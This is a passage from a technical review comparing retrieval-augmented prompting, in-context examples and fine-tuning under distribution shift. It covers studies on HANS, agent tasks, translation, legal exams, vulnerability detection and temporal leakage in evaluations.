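When the training data included added inferences, splitting each document into separate sentences helped. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a sentence if the preceding text already makes it easy to predict. *New News* (2025) reports a more extreme version of this effect in Qwen2.5 models, where placing the news in front of the training examples almost completely prevented the models from learning it. The best remedy in that study, across model sizes, was to train on questions and answers that the model had generated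 about the news.

Generating inferences in advance requires some idea of what people will ask. A celebrity's description has an obvious reversal, but a court decision might later matter for a point nobody thought to write out. *Latent learning* makes this argument for retrieval, which can happen after the question arrives. In its experiments, a program always supplied at least one relevant document, usually among several irrelevant ones. On held-out reversals, the model with these documents did very well, while the model without them scored close to zero.

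Even with perfect retrieval, the model scored only about 12% on held-out reversals when no single training text showed a relation together with its reversal. Besides retrieval, the model had to be trained to use information from its context.

### An earlier comparison with models of equal size

By 2023, several studies had reported that in-context examples generalise better than fine-tuning, but they often compared very different models. One compared GPT-3 with RoBERTa-large, which has about 500 times fewer weights. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the same models and the same number of examples for both methods.

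In the main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models can learn to answer yes whenever the sentences share most of their words. The shifted test, HANS, contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge".

Mosbach and colleagues used seven of Meta's OPT models and drew ten random sets of 16 examples from each of two ordinary datasets, RTE and MNLI. The table shows how many points higher, on average, fine-tuning scored on HANS than in-context examples did with a model of the same size.

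| Number of weights | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The two smallest models showed almost no difference. But when the models compared were of unequal size, the 30-billion-parameter model using in-context examples from RTE beat the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model by 9 points. At least some of the earlier advantage of in-context examples therefore probably came from using larger models.

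The table doesn't support Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning was also better at 30 billion weights. For their main graphs, they chose when to stop training by scores on the shifted test, whereas the table reports models chosen by the ordinary test, as someone without shifted data would have to do. Scores with in-context examples also had little room to fall on HANS, because most of the models using them scored close to what they would get by always giving the more common answer.

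This study is dated in two ways. OPT's context window held only 2,048 tokens, so even 32 examples from RTE did not fit in a prompt, whereas Lampinen and colleagues could include whole datasets. The in-context examples were also chosen at random, so the results don't show how well retrieving similar examples would have worked.

### Equal data on an artificial language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) re-examined MNLI in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* and confirmed part of the 2023 result, finding that fine-tuning still generalised better. They also built artificial languages, because they suspected that public datasets like MNLI had leaked into pretraining and that nobody had defined precisely how far the shifted test was from the training data.

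A set of rules generates strings of digits. One rule, for example, replaces a symbol with either "9 8 7" or "8 7", with equal probability. After learning from some strings, a model should give higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones that differ by a single digit. The measure is AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Changing between one and five rules creates shifted tests at known distances.

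On the original language, fine-tuning brought all 18 models above 0.99 once they had enough examples, such as 512. In-context learning with up to 32 examples varied much more, and model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning was also better for most models given the same number of examples.

The two methods performed about equally on the changed languages, so these results give no reason to prefer either. Both did well only on the nearest language, which had one changed rule. Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared because both did badly on the others.

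These results are compatible with the large advantage that Lampinen and colleagues found for the prompt, because the tasks differ. In the tests by Mosbach and Ghosh, the model must apply a pattern from the examples to new inputs. In most of Lampinen's tests, the model must answer a question that approaches a stated fact from another direction.

Precedents are mostly used in the first way. A past patent and its codes show how to label a new patent, and nobody asks the model to recall the old patent from its codes. Lampinen's results are therefore better evidence about retrieved documents. They agree with the results of the test on changing facts, where Llama learned most single facts through LoRA but could rarely combine them. They are weaker evidence that retrieved precedents would beat fine-tuning when the test patents come from a later year.

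### How fine-tuning can distort good features

One explanation for fine-tuning's losses on shifted data comes from research on images. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, divided a network into two parts. The lower layers turn an image into features, a list of numbers that describe it, and the output layer turns the features into an answer. Full fine-tuning changes both parts, while linear probing trains only a new output layer.

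Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten image tests in which the test data differed from the training data. In one, a model learned to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears, then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Ordinary tests | Shifted tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
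| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

To explain the pattern, they analysed a two-layer linear model, in which the prediction for an input x is vᵀBx. The matrix B computes the features and the vector v is the output layer. If X holds the training inputs, one per row, and Y the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

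2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Let u be a direction absent from the training data, so that Xu = 0. Multiplying the gradient by u gives zero, so training never changes Bu, the features in that direction. But all directions share v, which adapts to the features that training has changed.

A model with two inputs and one feature illustrates the problem. It predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the correct answer is 20x₁ + 20x₂. Suppose pretraining has produced b₁ = b₂ = 3. This feature is good because setting v = 20/3 gives the right answer for every input. The new output layer starts at v = 0, and the only training example is x = (1, 0), with answer 20.

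The error on this example is e = vb₁ − 20, and the loss is e². Gradient descent with very small steps changes the three numbers at these rates:

- v changes at −2eb₁
- b₁ changes at −2ev
- b₂ does not change, because x₂ is zero in the training example

Therefore v² and b₁² both change at the rate −4evb₁, so b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 9 − 0 = 9. Training ends when the error is zero, which means vb₁ = 20. The positive solution to these two equations is b₁ = 5 and v = 4, since 25 − 16 = 9 and 5 × 4 = 20.

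| | b₁ | b₂ | v | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Linear probing | 3 | 3 | 6.67 | 20 | 20 |

Both methods fit the training example perfectly, but full fine-tuning gets the unseen direction wrong. It increased b₁ from 3 to 5, so v rose only to 4, which is too small for the unchanged b₂. Stopping early would not help, because the prediction for (0, 1) is 3v and v rises steadily from 0 to 4, so the prediction never exceeds 12.

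Training the output layer first avoids the problem in this example. Full fine-tuning would then start from v = 6.67, where the error is already zero, and would change nothing.

Kumar and colleagues' general theorem extends this result to many dimensions. As the pretrained features approach perfection, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's, at every moment of training. The theorem requires that the new output layer start at zero or at random values, that the shifted data include directions absent from training, and that the features be neither confined to the training directions nor perpendicular to them.

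The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two shifted tests that closely copied the original data, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were poor. Fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, even when the team used the shifted test itself to decide when to stop training.

### Why LoRA on a large model may behave differently

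Kumar's theorem assumes that fine-tuning starts with a new output layer, but a language model can answer in ordinary words with the one it already has. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT to answer "Yes" or "No" using its existing output layer. On RTE, this gave better results overall than adding a randomly initialised output layer, and LoRA did about as well as training all the weights.

The distortion also depends on how much training changes the features. If the features in the example had started at (30, 30) instead of (3, 3), the same training would have moved b₁ only to about 30.007, and the prediction for (0, 1) would have been 19.995, so the distortion would hardly have affected the answer. A large model that already does a task fairly well may need only a similarly small adjustment.

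One step of the derivation also fails for LoRA. LoRA adds a term BAh, where B (not the feature matrix above) starts at zero and A starts at random values. For a direction u that never occurs among the layer's training inputs, Au keeps its random starting value, but B changes, so BAu is usually no longer zero. LoRA can therefore change features in unseen directions, which stay fixed in the linear model. The derivation doesn't show whether this helps or harms accuracy in those directions.

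Real data rarely fall entirely outside the training directions. For example, papers or patents from a new year share most of their vocabulary with earlier ones. Even in the bear example's dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of the shifted images by 0.0167 on average, not much less than the 0.0188 for images like those in training.

Training can still discard useful information in another way. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3-8B to sort pairs of numbers into two classes with meaningless names. Fine-tuning and in-context learning used the same examples in the same order and reached similar accuracy. But by the middle layers, the fine-tuned model represented inputs mainly by their class, while the model with examples in its prompt kept more of the differences between individual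 inputs.

LoRA reduced this collapse, but its representations were still closer to those of full fine-tuning than to those of in-context learning. Freezing the output layer didn't prevent the collapse, so a badly initialised output layer can't be the whole cause. Confavreux and colleagues did not test the models on shifted data, so it is unknown whether the lost differences would matter there. In-context learning also failed when the examples alternated strictly between the two classes. The model then gave the same answer for every new pair, regardless of the numbers.

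Something similar might have contributed to LoRA's losses on the climate passages and to the direct model's losses on withheld reaction types, but neither study examined the models' internal features.

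## Training a model to use retrieved examples

Fine-tuning can also be combined with retrieval. Sun and colleagues trained their chemistry model on prompts that contained precedents, and other teams have tried this approach, called retrieval-conditioned fine-tuning, on quite different tasks. How well it works on shifted data depends on both what the search finds at test time and how the team chose the examples for the training prompts.

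### Household chores and science tasks

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act in two text-based simulations. In ALFWorld, the model reads a description of a house and types commands to complete a chore, such as heating a potato and putting it on a table. In ScienceWorld, it carries out school science tasks, such as boiling water or growing a plant.

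The retrieval method, ExpRAG, stores full records of past attempts, including the task, every command and every reply from the simulation. A scripted program supplied with each simulation produced the records, some of which are of failed attempts. For a new task, ExpRAG finds the two records with the most similar task descriptions and adds them to the prompt, marked as successes or failures. Each record is a precedent in which the "answer" is a whole sequence of commands.

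The team trained models on the easier types of task and withheld the harder ones. In ALFWorld, for instance, the models learned to clean an object and put it away, but did not see heating or cooling tasks until the test. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four models with about four to eight billion weights. The last row shows ExpRAG-LoRA, a method in which the training prompts also contained retrieved records.

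| Method | ALFWorld, trained types | ALFWorld, withheld types | ScienceWorld, trained types | ScienceWorld, withheld types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExpRAG alone | 56 | 44 | 23 | 12 |
| LoRA alone | 86 | 20 | 29 | 11 |
| LoRA, with records added only at test time | 82 | 52 | 32 | 18 |
| ExpRAG-LoRA | 91 | 86 | 45 | 27 |

Models trained with LoRA alone did well on the ALFWorld task types they had trained on and badly on the others. Qwen 2.5-7B completed 21% of tasks of the withheld types after LoRA training, slightly less than the 23% it completed with no training. ExpRAG-LoRA did much better than LoRA alone on the withheld ALFWorld types with all four models. In ScienceWorld it helped three of the four, but made no difference to Gemma 3-4B, the smallest.

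However, the store contained 1,805 ALFWorld records of exactly the withheld types, while LoRA alone had none. Someone with these records could also train on them. When Ferraz and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-7B with LoRA on all six ALFWorld types, it completed 94% of the same test tasks. ExpRAG-LoRA, trained on three types and using records of the others, completed about 87%. So the combined method's main advantage here is that it can handle a new type of task without retraining.

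### When the store lacks the withheld types

Ferraz and colleagues then changed the store but kept the weights fixed. The next table shows the percentage of withheld-type tasks that Ministral 3-8B completed, averaged over three runs. "LoRA" means the model trained without records but given them at test time.

| Records in the store | ALFWorld: ExpRAG | ALFWorld: LoRA | ALFWorld: ExpRAG-LoRA | ScienceWorld: ExpRAG | ScienceWorld: LoRA | ScienceWorld: ExpRAG-LoRA |
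| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All records of withheld types | 44.3 | 68.3 | 91.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| Five per withheld type | 36.1 | 50.8 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| Only records of trained types | 8.7 | 29.5 | 41.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| None | 0.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

Five records of each task type were almost as useful as hundreds. This is encouraging for anyone who has only a few solved cases in a new class, but ALFWorld tasks of one type are so alike that almost any record of the right type is a close match.

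Without any records of the withheld types, ExpRAG-LoRA lost more than half of its successes in ALFWorld and most of them in ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld it also did worse than the LoRA model. This happened with all six models the team tested when the store was empty. Each comparison used only 64 tasks, but the direction was the same every time, so training with records probably made the models less able to do these tasks without them.

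Failed attempts can also be useful records. Ministral first attempted every withheld ALFWorld task without training or precedents, and failed them all. With only these failures in the store, ExpRAG-LoRA completed 60.7% of the tasks, about twice as many as with an empty store. The LoRA model gained nothing from the same records. Some of the benefit may come from learning where objects are, since the failures came from the test tasks themselves. The same approach didn't work in ScienceWorld, where ExpRAG-LoRA completed only 4.7% of the tasks.

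### How to choose the examples for training

ExpRAG-LoRA always trained with the closest records available. *Contrast Matters* tests whether that is a good choice. The team fine-tuned four open models to translate English into four languages and tested each on general and specialised texts, giving 32 combinations. They also ran smaller tests on writing database queries and semantic parsing (turning a request into a structured command).

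The study compares different ways of choosing the examples in the training prompts.

Models fine-tuned with random examples learned to translate but largely stopped using the examples in the prompt. In almost all of the 32 combinations, their accuracy stayed about the same whether the examples were unrelated to the test sentence or nearly identical to it. When a very similar example was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. This is probably because a random example rarely helps predict the answer, so learning to use it does little to improve the model's predictions during training.

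Training with only the most similar examples caused the opposite problem. These models made good use of close matches, but in translation they were the least accurate of the fine-tuned models when no close match was available. They also sometimes copied an example's translation. Given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report, one model returned the Tamil translation of an example about a fire in an Iraqi prison, although the two sentences had little in common except the word "Iraq".

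The team measured copying by including a paraphrase of the test sentence among the examples in the prompt, then shuffling the examples' translations. A model that matches sentences by meaning should give the translation now paired with the paraphrase, even though it is wrong, while one that copies indiscriminately may give any of the others. Models trained on similar examples copied these other translations more often. Nobody would use such a prompt in practice, so the test shows a tendency to copy but doesn't measure how often models copy in normal use.

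The database task was an exception. Training only with similar examples did no harm there when close matches were missing, probably because the training pool was small. Even the most similar examples were often not very similar, so the model still trained on some poor matches.

### A mixed training batch

The remedy in *Contrast Matters* is to vary how similar the examples are. Half of the training prompts contain random examples, a quarter contain the most similar ones, and a quarter contain one example chosen for its similarity among random ones. An invented batch of four might look like this:

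| Sentence to translate | Examples in the prompt | What the model has to practise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one tablet each morning. | A budget vote, a football match, a storm | Translating without help |
| The court rejected the appeal. | A recipe, a late train, a school trip | Translating without help |
| Do not drive after taking this medicine. | Three other warnings about medicines | Using related wording |
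| Keep the vaccine in a fridge. | Storing insulin, an election, a concert | Finding the one useful example |

In a tenth of the prompts with random or most similar examples, a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated, with the correct translation, replaces one example. The first prompt might then include "Every morning, take a single tablet". This gives the model some practice with near-perfect matches, which may be rare in the training pool.

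Models trained this way were among the most accurate at every level of similarity. Leaving out the paraphrases reduced accuracy on test prompts with a very close match, and leaving out the real similar examples reduced it on prompts with a moderate match.

The evidence for mixing useful and useless examples within one prompt is weaker. Without the paraphrases, alternating between prompts with random examples and prompts with similar ones worked as well as mixing them. The paper argues that a model trained on alternating prompts could learn to switch between ignoring the whole prompt and copying from it. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't show it.

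The scheme might also reduce the dependence on records in ScienceWorld, but neither team tested it there. All the training methods in *Contrast Matters* also varied the number of examples from zero to five, so some training prompts contained no examples. ExpRAG-LoRA's training included no such prompts.

### What supporting text costs

Helpful text in the training prompts can also reduce how much a model learns about the task itself. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, measured this with multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. They used LoRA to train five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and put eight short sentences before each question.

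Another language model generated the sentences, which either supported the right answer or were about a different subject. For a question about which illness causes symptoms like anxiety, a supporting sentence stated that hyperthyroidism involves an overactive thyroid gland. At test time, the models received no sentences, supporting sentences, or misleading ones written to favour a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five models.

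| Training prompts | Tested with no text | Tested with supporting text | Tested with misleading text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 46.9 | 77.6 | 29.8 |
| Questions only | 50.1 | 73.9 | 36.4 |
| Eight unrelated sentences | 49.2 | 73.6 | 36.3 |
| Four supporting, four unrelated | 47.1 | 84.0 | 21.9 |
| Eight supporting sentences | 44.7 | 84.1 | 20.2 |

Training with eight supporting sentences gave the best results when such text was available. Without it, the trained models did worse than models that had not been fine-tuned, and they did worse still when given misleading text.

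Uzunoglu and colleagues tested all the models with eight unrelated sentences in the prompt, in case the models trained with text had scored lower only because they were unused to a prompt without any. The models trained on supporting text still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than those trained on unrelated text, so the format of the prompt can't be the main cause of their lower scores.

The size of the gradient may explain why supporting text has this effect. Training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The gradient with respect to that answer's score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is p − 1. Suppose the model would give the right answer a probability of 0.4 on its own, but 0.9 with supporting text. The gradient shrinks from −0.6 to −0.1, so the example changes the weights much less. The model can still learn to read the text, but training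 pushes it less strongly to store the fact.

Training on mixed prompts, with four supporting and four unrelated sentences, worked almost as well as training on eight supporting sentences when the test text was helpful. It also recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost when there was no text. But it gave hardly any protection against misleading text, probably because the training prompts never contained any. The same might be true of the mixed scheme for translation, whose training examples were sometimes irrelevant but not deliberately wrong. A precedent with an outdated label is much more like a misleading sentence than like an unrelated one.

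The choice of which layers to train affects how well a model handles supporting and misleading text. In the three smallest models, training only the attention layers, which move information between words in the prompt, gave better results with supporting text. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave accuracy 6 to 12 points higher with misleading text. A team that expects its precedents to become outdated could therefore consider applying LoRA only to the feed-forward layers.

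These sentences are closer to retrieved documents than to precedents, and the model that wrote them was instructed to make them support or undermine the answer. A real search would return weaker evidence for and against the answer, so training on it would probably have smaller effects.

### Small models and Bangladeshi law

A small model may need training before it benefits from retrieved text at all. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues tested this in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), using questions from Bangladesh's 2022 and 2023 bar exams in Bangla and English translation. They trained three Qwen3.5 models with LoRA on 1,948 legal questions and answers, with the relevant law in every prompt. At test time, the models received either no law or five sections found by a search.

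Each model answered every question three times. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly at least twice, averaged over both years and both languages. Where the prompt included the law, the percentage is also averaged over two search methods.

| Number of weights | Untrained, no law | Untrained, with law | Trained, no law | Trained, with law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
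| 0.8 billion | 23.0 | 22.9 | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| 2 billion | 25.3 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 36.5 |
| 4 billion | 39.8 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 46.9 |

The smallest model gained nothing from the law before training and about seven points afterwards. The largest model could already use the law, so training added less. Mahadi and colleagues' main score is stricter, counting a question as correct only if all three answers are correct. On that score, training raised the smallest model's average from 1.8 to 15.9 but lowered the largest model's from 26.9 to 24.8, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Because the strict score also depends on consistency, it makes the smallest model's improvement look larger than its gain of about seven points on individual answers.

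The study can't show that putting the law in the training prompts caused the improvement, because it doesn't include a model trained on the same questions without the law. Some of the gain probably came from clearer answers, since the 2-billion-parameter model gave no readable choice in about a fifth of its answers before training and in under 1% after. The exam also covers the same laws as the training questions, so the results are evidence about using supplied text, not about new subjects or later years.

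The agent study includes the missing comparison and suggests that small models can learn to use precedents. Gemma 3-4B scored 74% on the withheld ALFWorld task types after training with records, but 3% when it received records only at test time. It gained nothing in ScienceWorld, however, so small models seem to benefit mainly when the precedent is easy to follow.

### When close neighbours become rarer

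The results from Uzunoglu and colleagues make it possible to estimate how a shift could reverse the ranking of two training methods. Compared with training on questions only, training with eight supporting sentences changed accuracy by about +10 points with supporting text, −5 with no text and −16 with misleading text. Let s, n and m be the shares of test questions for which a search returns supporting, useless and misleading text, and treat useless text as equivalent to none. Then

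expected change in accuracy ≈ 10s − 5n − 16m

Suppose, for illustration, that the shares on a clean split are 80%, 10% and 10%. Training with supporting text then adds about 8 − 0.5 − 1.6 = 5.9 points. If a shift changes the shares to 40%, 20% and 40%, the result is 4 − 1 − 6.4, a loss of 3.4 points. Only the quality of the retrieved text has changed, not the model's weights. The effects would differ for another task.

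The ranking can reverse at a very different point in other settings. In ScienceWorld, ExpRAG-LoRA completed 47.9% of tasks of the withheld types when it had records of the same types and 9.4% when it had records of other types, while LoRA without any records completed 14.6%. If those rates held for any mixture of tasks, ExpRAG-LoRA would outperform LoRA once the store had records of the right type for about 14% of them. In ALFWorld, it outperformed LoRA even when the store had no records of the right types. Training with retrieved examples can therefore be worthwhile even if good matches are fairly rare, as long as poor ones do little harm.

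Ordinary training teaches a model to rely too much on precedents, because those it retrieves during training are better than those it will retrieve for later test data. For example, in a pool of patents from 2010–2022, a search for neighbours of a 2020 patent can return patents from the same year, or even from the same inventor. For a 2025 patent, the same search can return only patents from 2022 or earlier.

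One remedy is to build the expected gap into the training prompts. To prepare for data three years newer than the store, a team could give each training item only precedents at least three years older than it. To prepare for new classes, it could remove all precedents of the item's own class from some of the prompts. None of these studies tested either idea, but training with less closely matched precedents may help, since the chemistry model did better on 2025 reactions when its training precedents were drawn from the ten closest matches instead of always being the closest five.

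The date gap could also help the model handle outdated labels, a problem that random examples don't reproduce. If a subject heading changed in 2018, a 2019 training paper would appear with similar 2016 papers that carry the old heading, and copying their labels would give the wrong answer. The model could then learn to rely less on old labels, but only if the training years contain changes like the later ones.

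## How a test can misrank retrieval and fine-tuning

Two studies on finding security flaws in code appear to contradict each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Trad and Chehab, 2025) found that prompting with retrieved examples beat a fine-tuned Gemini model by about 15 points. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2025) concluded that fine-tuning is crucial and prompting ineffective. Most of the conflict comes from how the two teams set up their tests.

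### Flaws in code

Trad and Chehab gave Gemini 1.5 Flash functions with known flaws and asked which of four types of flaw each one contained. Ouchebara and Dupont asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a function was flawed at all, using equal numbers of flawed and safe functions. They ran every method on two collections, BigVul and PrimeVul. BigVul dates from 2020, and other researchers have questioned the accuracy of its labels. PrimeVul, from 2024, was labelled more carefully and has fewer duplicates.

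The table shows F1 scores in per cent. Prompts with examples had ten examples in the test on flaw types and six in the other two tests. CodeBERT is a small encoder for program code.

| Method | Flaw types | BigVul | PrimeVul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 36.4 | 36.3 | 41.0 |
| Random examples | 65.7 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Retrieved examples | 71.4 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuned language model, answering in words | 59.3 | 90.0 | 57.0 |
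| Fine-tuned language model with a classification layer | | 95.0 | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 91.2 | 92.0 | 76.0 |

In all three tests, retrieved examples beat random ones, and fine-tuned CodeBERT beat retrieved examples. The studies disagree about large language models that answer in words after fine-tuning.

Gemini's fine-tuning probably went badly. Because of a limit on Google's platform, Trad and Chehab trained Gemini on only 2,000 examples, and they used the default settings. The fine-tuned model gave exactly the right set of flaw types for 33.1% of functions. Copying the labels of the most similar function, with no language model, got 41.8% exactly right. Retrieval also improved with more examples, reaching an F1 of 74.1 with twenty.

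Ouchebara and Dupont found that fine-tuned Llama, answering in words, beat retrieval by 20 points on BigVul but lost to it by 10 on PrimeVul. When they instead fine-tuned the base version of Llama with a classification layer, fine-tuning led on PrimeVul by 7 points. The ranking on PrimeVul therefore depended on how the model gave its answer. They trained separate models for each collection, so the lower scores on PrimeVul don't measure how much performance drops when a model trained on one collection is tested on the other. They also used one split of each collection and reported no confidence intervals.

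One comparison in their study gave both methods the same evidence. The team retrieved six similar functions and either put them in the prompt or briefly trained the model on them before it answered. On BigVul, brief training raised the F1 score for flawed functions from 69.2 to 79.2, and on PrimeVul from 66 to 72. According to their description, the trained version also had a classification layer, which may explain part of the gain. The brief training depended on the same search, so this result isn't evidence against retrieval.

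### Later flaws in seven languages

Neither study tested later code separately. Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*. Their two tasks, across seven programming languages, were deciding whether a function is flawed and finding the flawed lines. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on flaws from 2016–2023, then tested it on other flaws from those years and on flaws from 2024–2025. For prompts with examples, a word-matching search chose three similar ones. The table shows accuracy for functions and F1 for lines, in per cent.

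| Test | GPT-4o alone | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with retrieved examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions, 2016–2023 | 49.9 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 72.0 |
| Functions, 2024–2025 | | | 54.8 | 78.7 |
| Lines, 2016–2023 | 33.1 | 60.5 | 45.5 | 66.4 |
| Lines, 2024–2025 | | | 34.2 | 34.5 |

On later data, the benefit of adding examples to the fine-tuned model grew from 13 points to 24 for functions but fell from 21 points to almost nothing for lines. Shu and colleagues take the later results as a sign that the model did not simply memorise its training data. They did not test retrieval alone on the later flaws, so the results can't show whether retrieval or fine-tuning holds up better over time.

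The function results may also reflect a quirk of the data. Each safe function is the repaired version of a flawed one, and Shu and colleagues split the functions at random within each language. They removed exact duplicates, but a repair often changes only a few lines, so the search could often find a nearly identical version of a test function with the opposite label. This would explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 36% right with retrieved examples, when guessing would give 50%. A more capable model might compare the two versions and identify the repaired one, which is much easier than spotting a flaw in unfamiliar code.

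Shu and colleagues also don't say where the examples for the 2024–2025 functions came from. If they came from the same two years, the 78.7% is weak evidence of how well old precedents work on new code.

### Search models trained on later text

The encoder that finds similar items also has a training date. If its training data includes text from after the test period, the test may overstate how well the system would have worked at the time.

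Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, measured this effect with 412,248 calls in which company executives answer analysts' questions. Brini trained encoders on calls up to the end of each year from 2010 to 2024. Each encoder had to pick out the answer to a question from all the answers in the same call. Brini compared, on the same questions, the encoder available at the time of a call with a later one.

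The result depended on how Brini trained the encoders. When each year's encoder continued training from the previous year's, the 2024 encoder ranked the right answer first 0.9 percentage points more often than the encoder available at the time. When every encoder started from scratch and trained on the same amount of text, the 2024 encoder had no advantage. Extra training on old calls didn't improve the encoders, so the gain in the first case came from the later text.

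A language model that read the three best matches gained some of this advantage. The later encoder's top three matches included the true answer for 65.8% of questions, compared with 63.5% for the encoder available at the time. After Brini removed the true answers from the collection, the language model's advantage almost disappeared. Precedents don't contain the answer to the new case, so this kind of leak may usually be small for them, although the evidence comes from one collection and fairly small encoders.

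Encoders also become less accurate as they age. On calls from the second quarter of 2025, the 2010 encoder was 4.0 points worse than the 2024 one. A team that keeps adding new cases to its store but never updates its encoder could therefore lose a little accuracy every year.

### Records that postdate the case

The stored records can also contain later information. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (Liu, Liu and Tan, 2026) studied a search for past decisions relevant to a new case at the European Court of Human Rights. The search uses passages in which other judgments cite a decision, because they often describe what the decision is about. Some of those judgments came after the new case, so nobody working on it could have read them.

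On cases from 2015–2017, citations not known to predate the new case accounted for 14.9% of the improvement over an ordinary word search (95% confidence interval 12.9% to 17.1%), so most of the improvement was legitimate. On cases from 2018–2022, a version restricted to earlier citations found 79.6% of the relevant decisions in its first 1,000 results, compared with 62.3% for the word search. Combining the word search with a simple citation count found 70.9%, so favouring decisions that courts cite often was enough to achieve about half of the restricted version's improvement.

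The restriction can also be too strict. Liu and colleagues found that performance fell by 3.3 points when they used only citations from before the test period began, instead of those from before each case. A judgment from 2015 is fair evidence for a case from 2017, even if both belong to the test period.

A precedent store should date each precedent by when its answer became available. A patent application from 2020, for example, may not receive its final subject codes until 2022. A store that files it under 2020 would give a test case from 2021 an answer that nobody had yet.

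### Outcomes the model already knows

A language model may know the answers to old test items from pretraining. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) had four models predict, without fine-tuning or examples, whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would finish or stop early.

The models could identify many of the trials. When Fezzi removed the title, registry number and enrolment from the descriptions and asked the models to identify each trial, they gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUC of 0.899 when given the trial's design without enrolment and 0.887 when given only the registry number and title, so the design added almost nothing once the model could identify the trial.

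On 136 other trials whose status became final from December 2025 onwards, Claude's AUC was only 0.722. Claude may have done worse because it had no memory of the outcomes, or because these trials were harder to predict. Its training data extend about six months beyond GPT-5.5's, so memory should help Claude most on trials that ended between the two cutoffs. But its lead over GPT-5.5 was only 0.01 on those trials, compared with 0.24 on trials that ended after both cutoffs. The 0.24 figure is uncertain because only nine of the later trials stopped early.

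Sorting test items by date is a common check for memorisation, but it can fail if the wrong date is used. Fezzi grouped the original 675 trials by when their results appeared, but even in the newest group, every trial had finished its main data collection before Claude's cutoff. Claude gave the exact registry number for 66% of the trials in that group.

Comparing with a model that can't have memorised the trials doesn't solve this. Fezzi trained a set of decision trees on older trials, and their AUC fell from 0.789 on the oldest group to 0.550 on the newest. The trees relied mainly on enrolment, and the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number. In the oldest group, trials that stopped early had far fewer patients than completed ones (a median of 63 against 311). In the newest group they had more (358 against about 229), so the main pattern the trees relied on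 no longer held, and the fall in AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the newer trials were harder.

Memorisation can also inflate retained gain, which rises when the baseline falls on the shifted split. If a model has memorised old items but not new ones, retrieval helps less on the old ones, so it can seem to become more useful over time. Using the same base model for retrieval and fine-tuning reduces this problem. A study that fine-tunes an older open model but tests retrieval with a newer commercial one lacks this protection.

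### Different mixtures of questions

One method's lead over another can change just because the test contains different questions. In *CARAT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one model on questions about crystals, using a simpler and a more detailed description of each crystal. The model scored 19.3 points higher with the more detailed description. The difference was only 2.0 points where both descriptions contained the information needed to answer, but 46.7 points where the simpler one lacked it.

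These figures imply that the simpler description was inadequate for about 39% of the questions. With the same model and descriptions, the overall lead would be about 29 points if such questions made up 60% of a later test set, and about 6 points if they made up 10%.

The same could happen with precedents. A precedent may supply a new label that a fine-tuned model has never seen, so a test set with many new labels will favour retrieval more than one with few. To correct for this, researchers can measure the gain separately for each type of question and combine the results with fixed weights:

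overall gain = w₁ × gain on type 1 + w₂ × gain on type 2 + …

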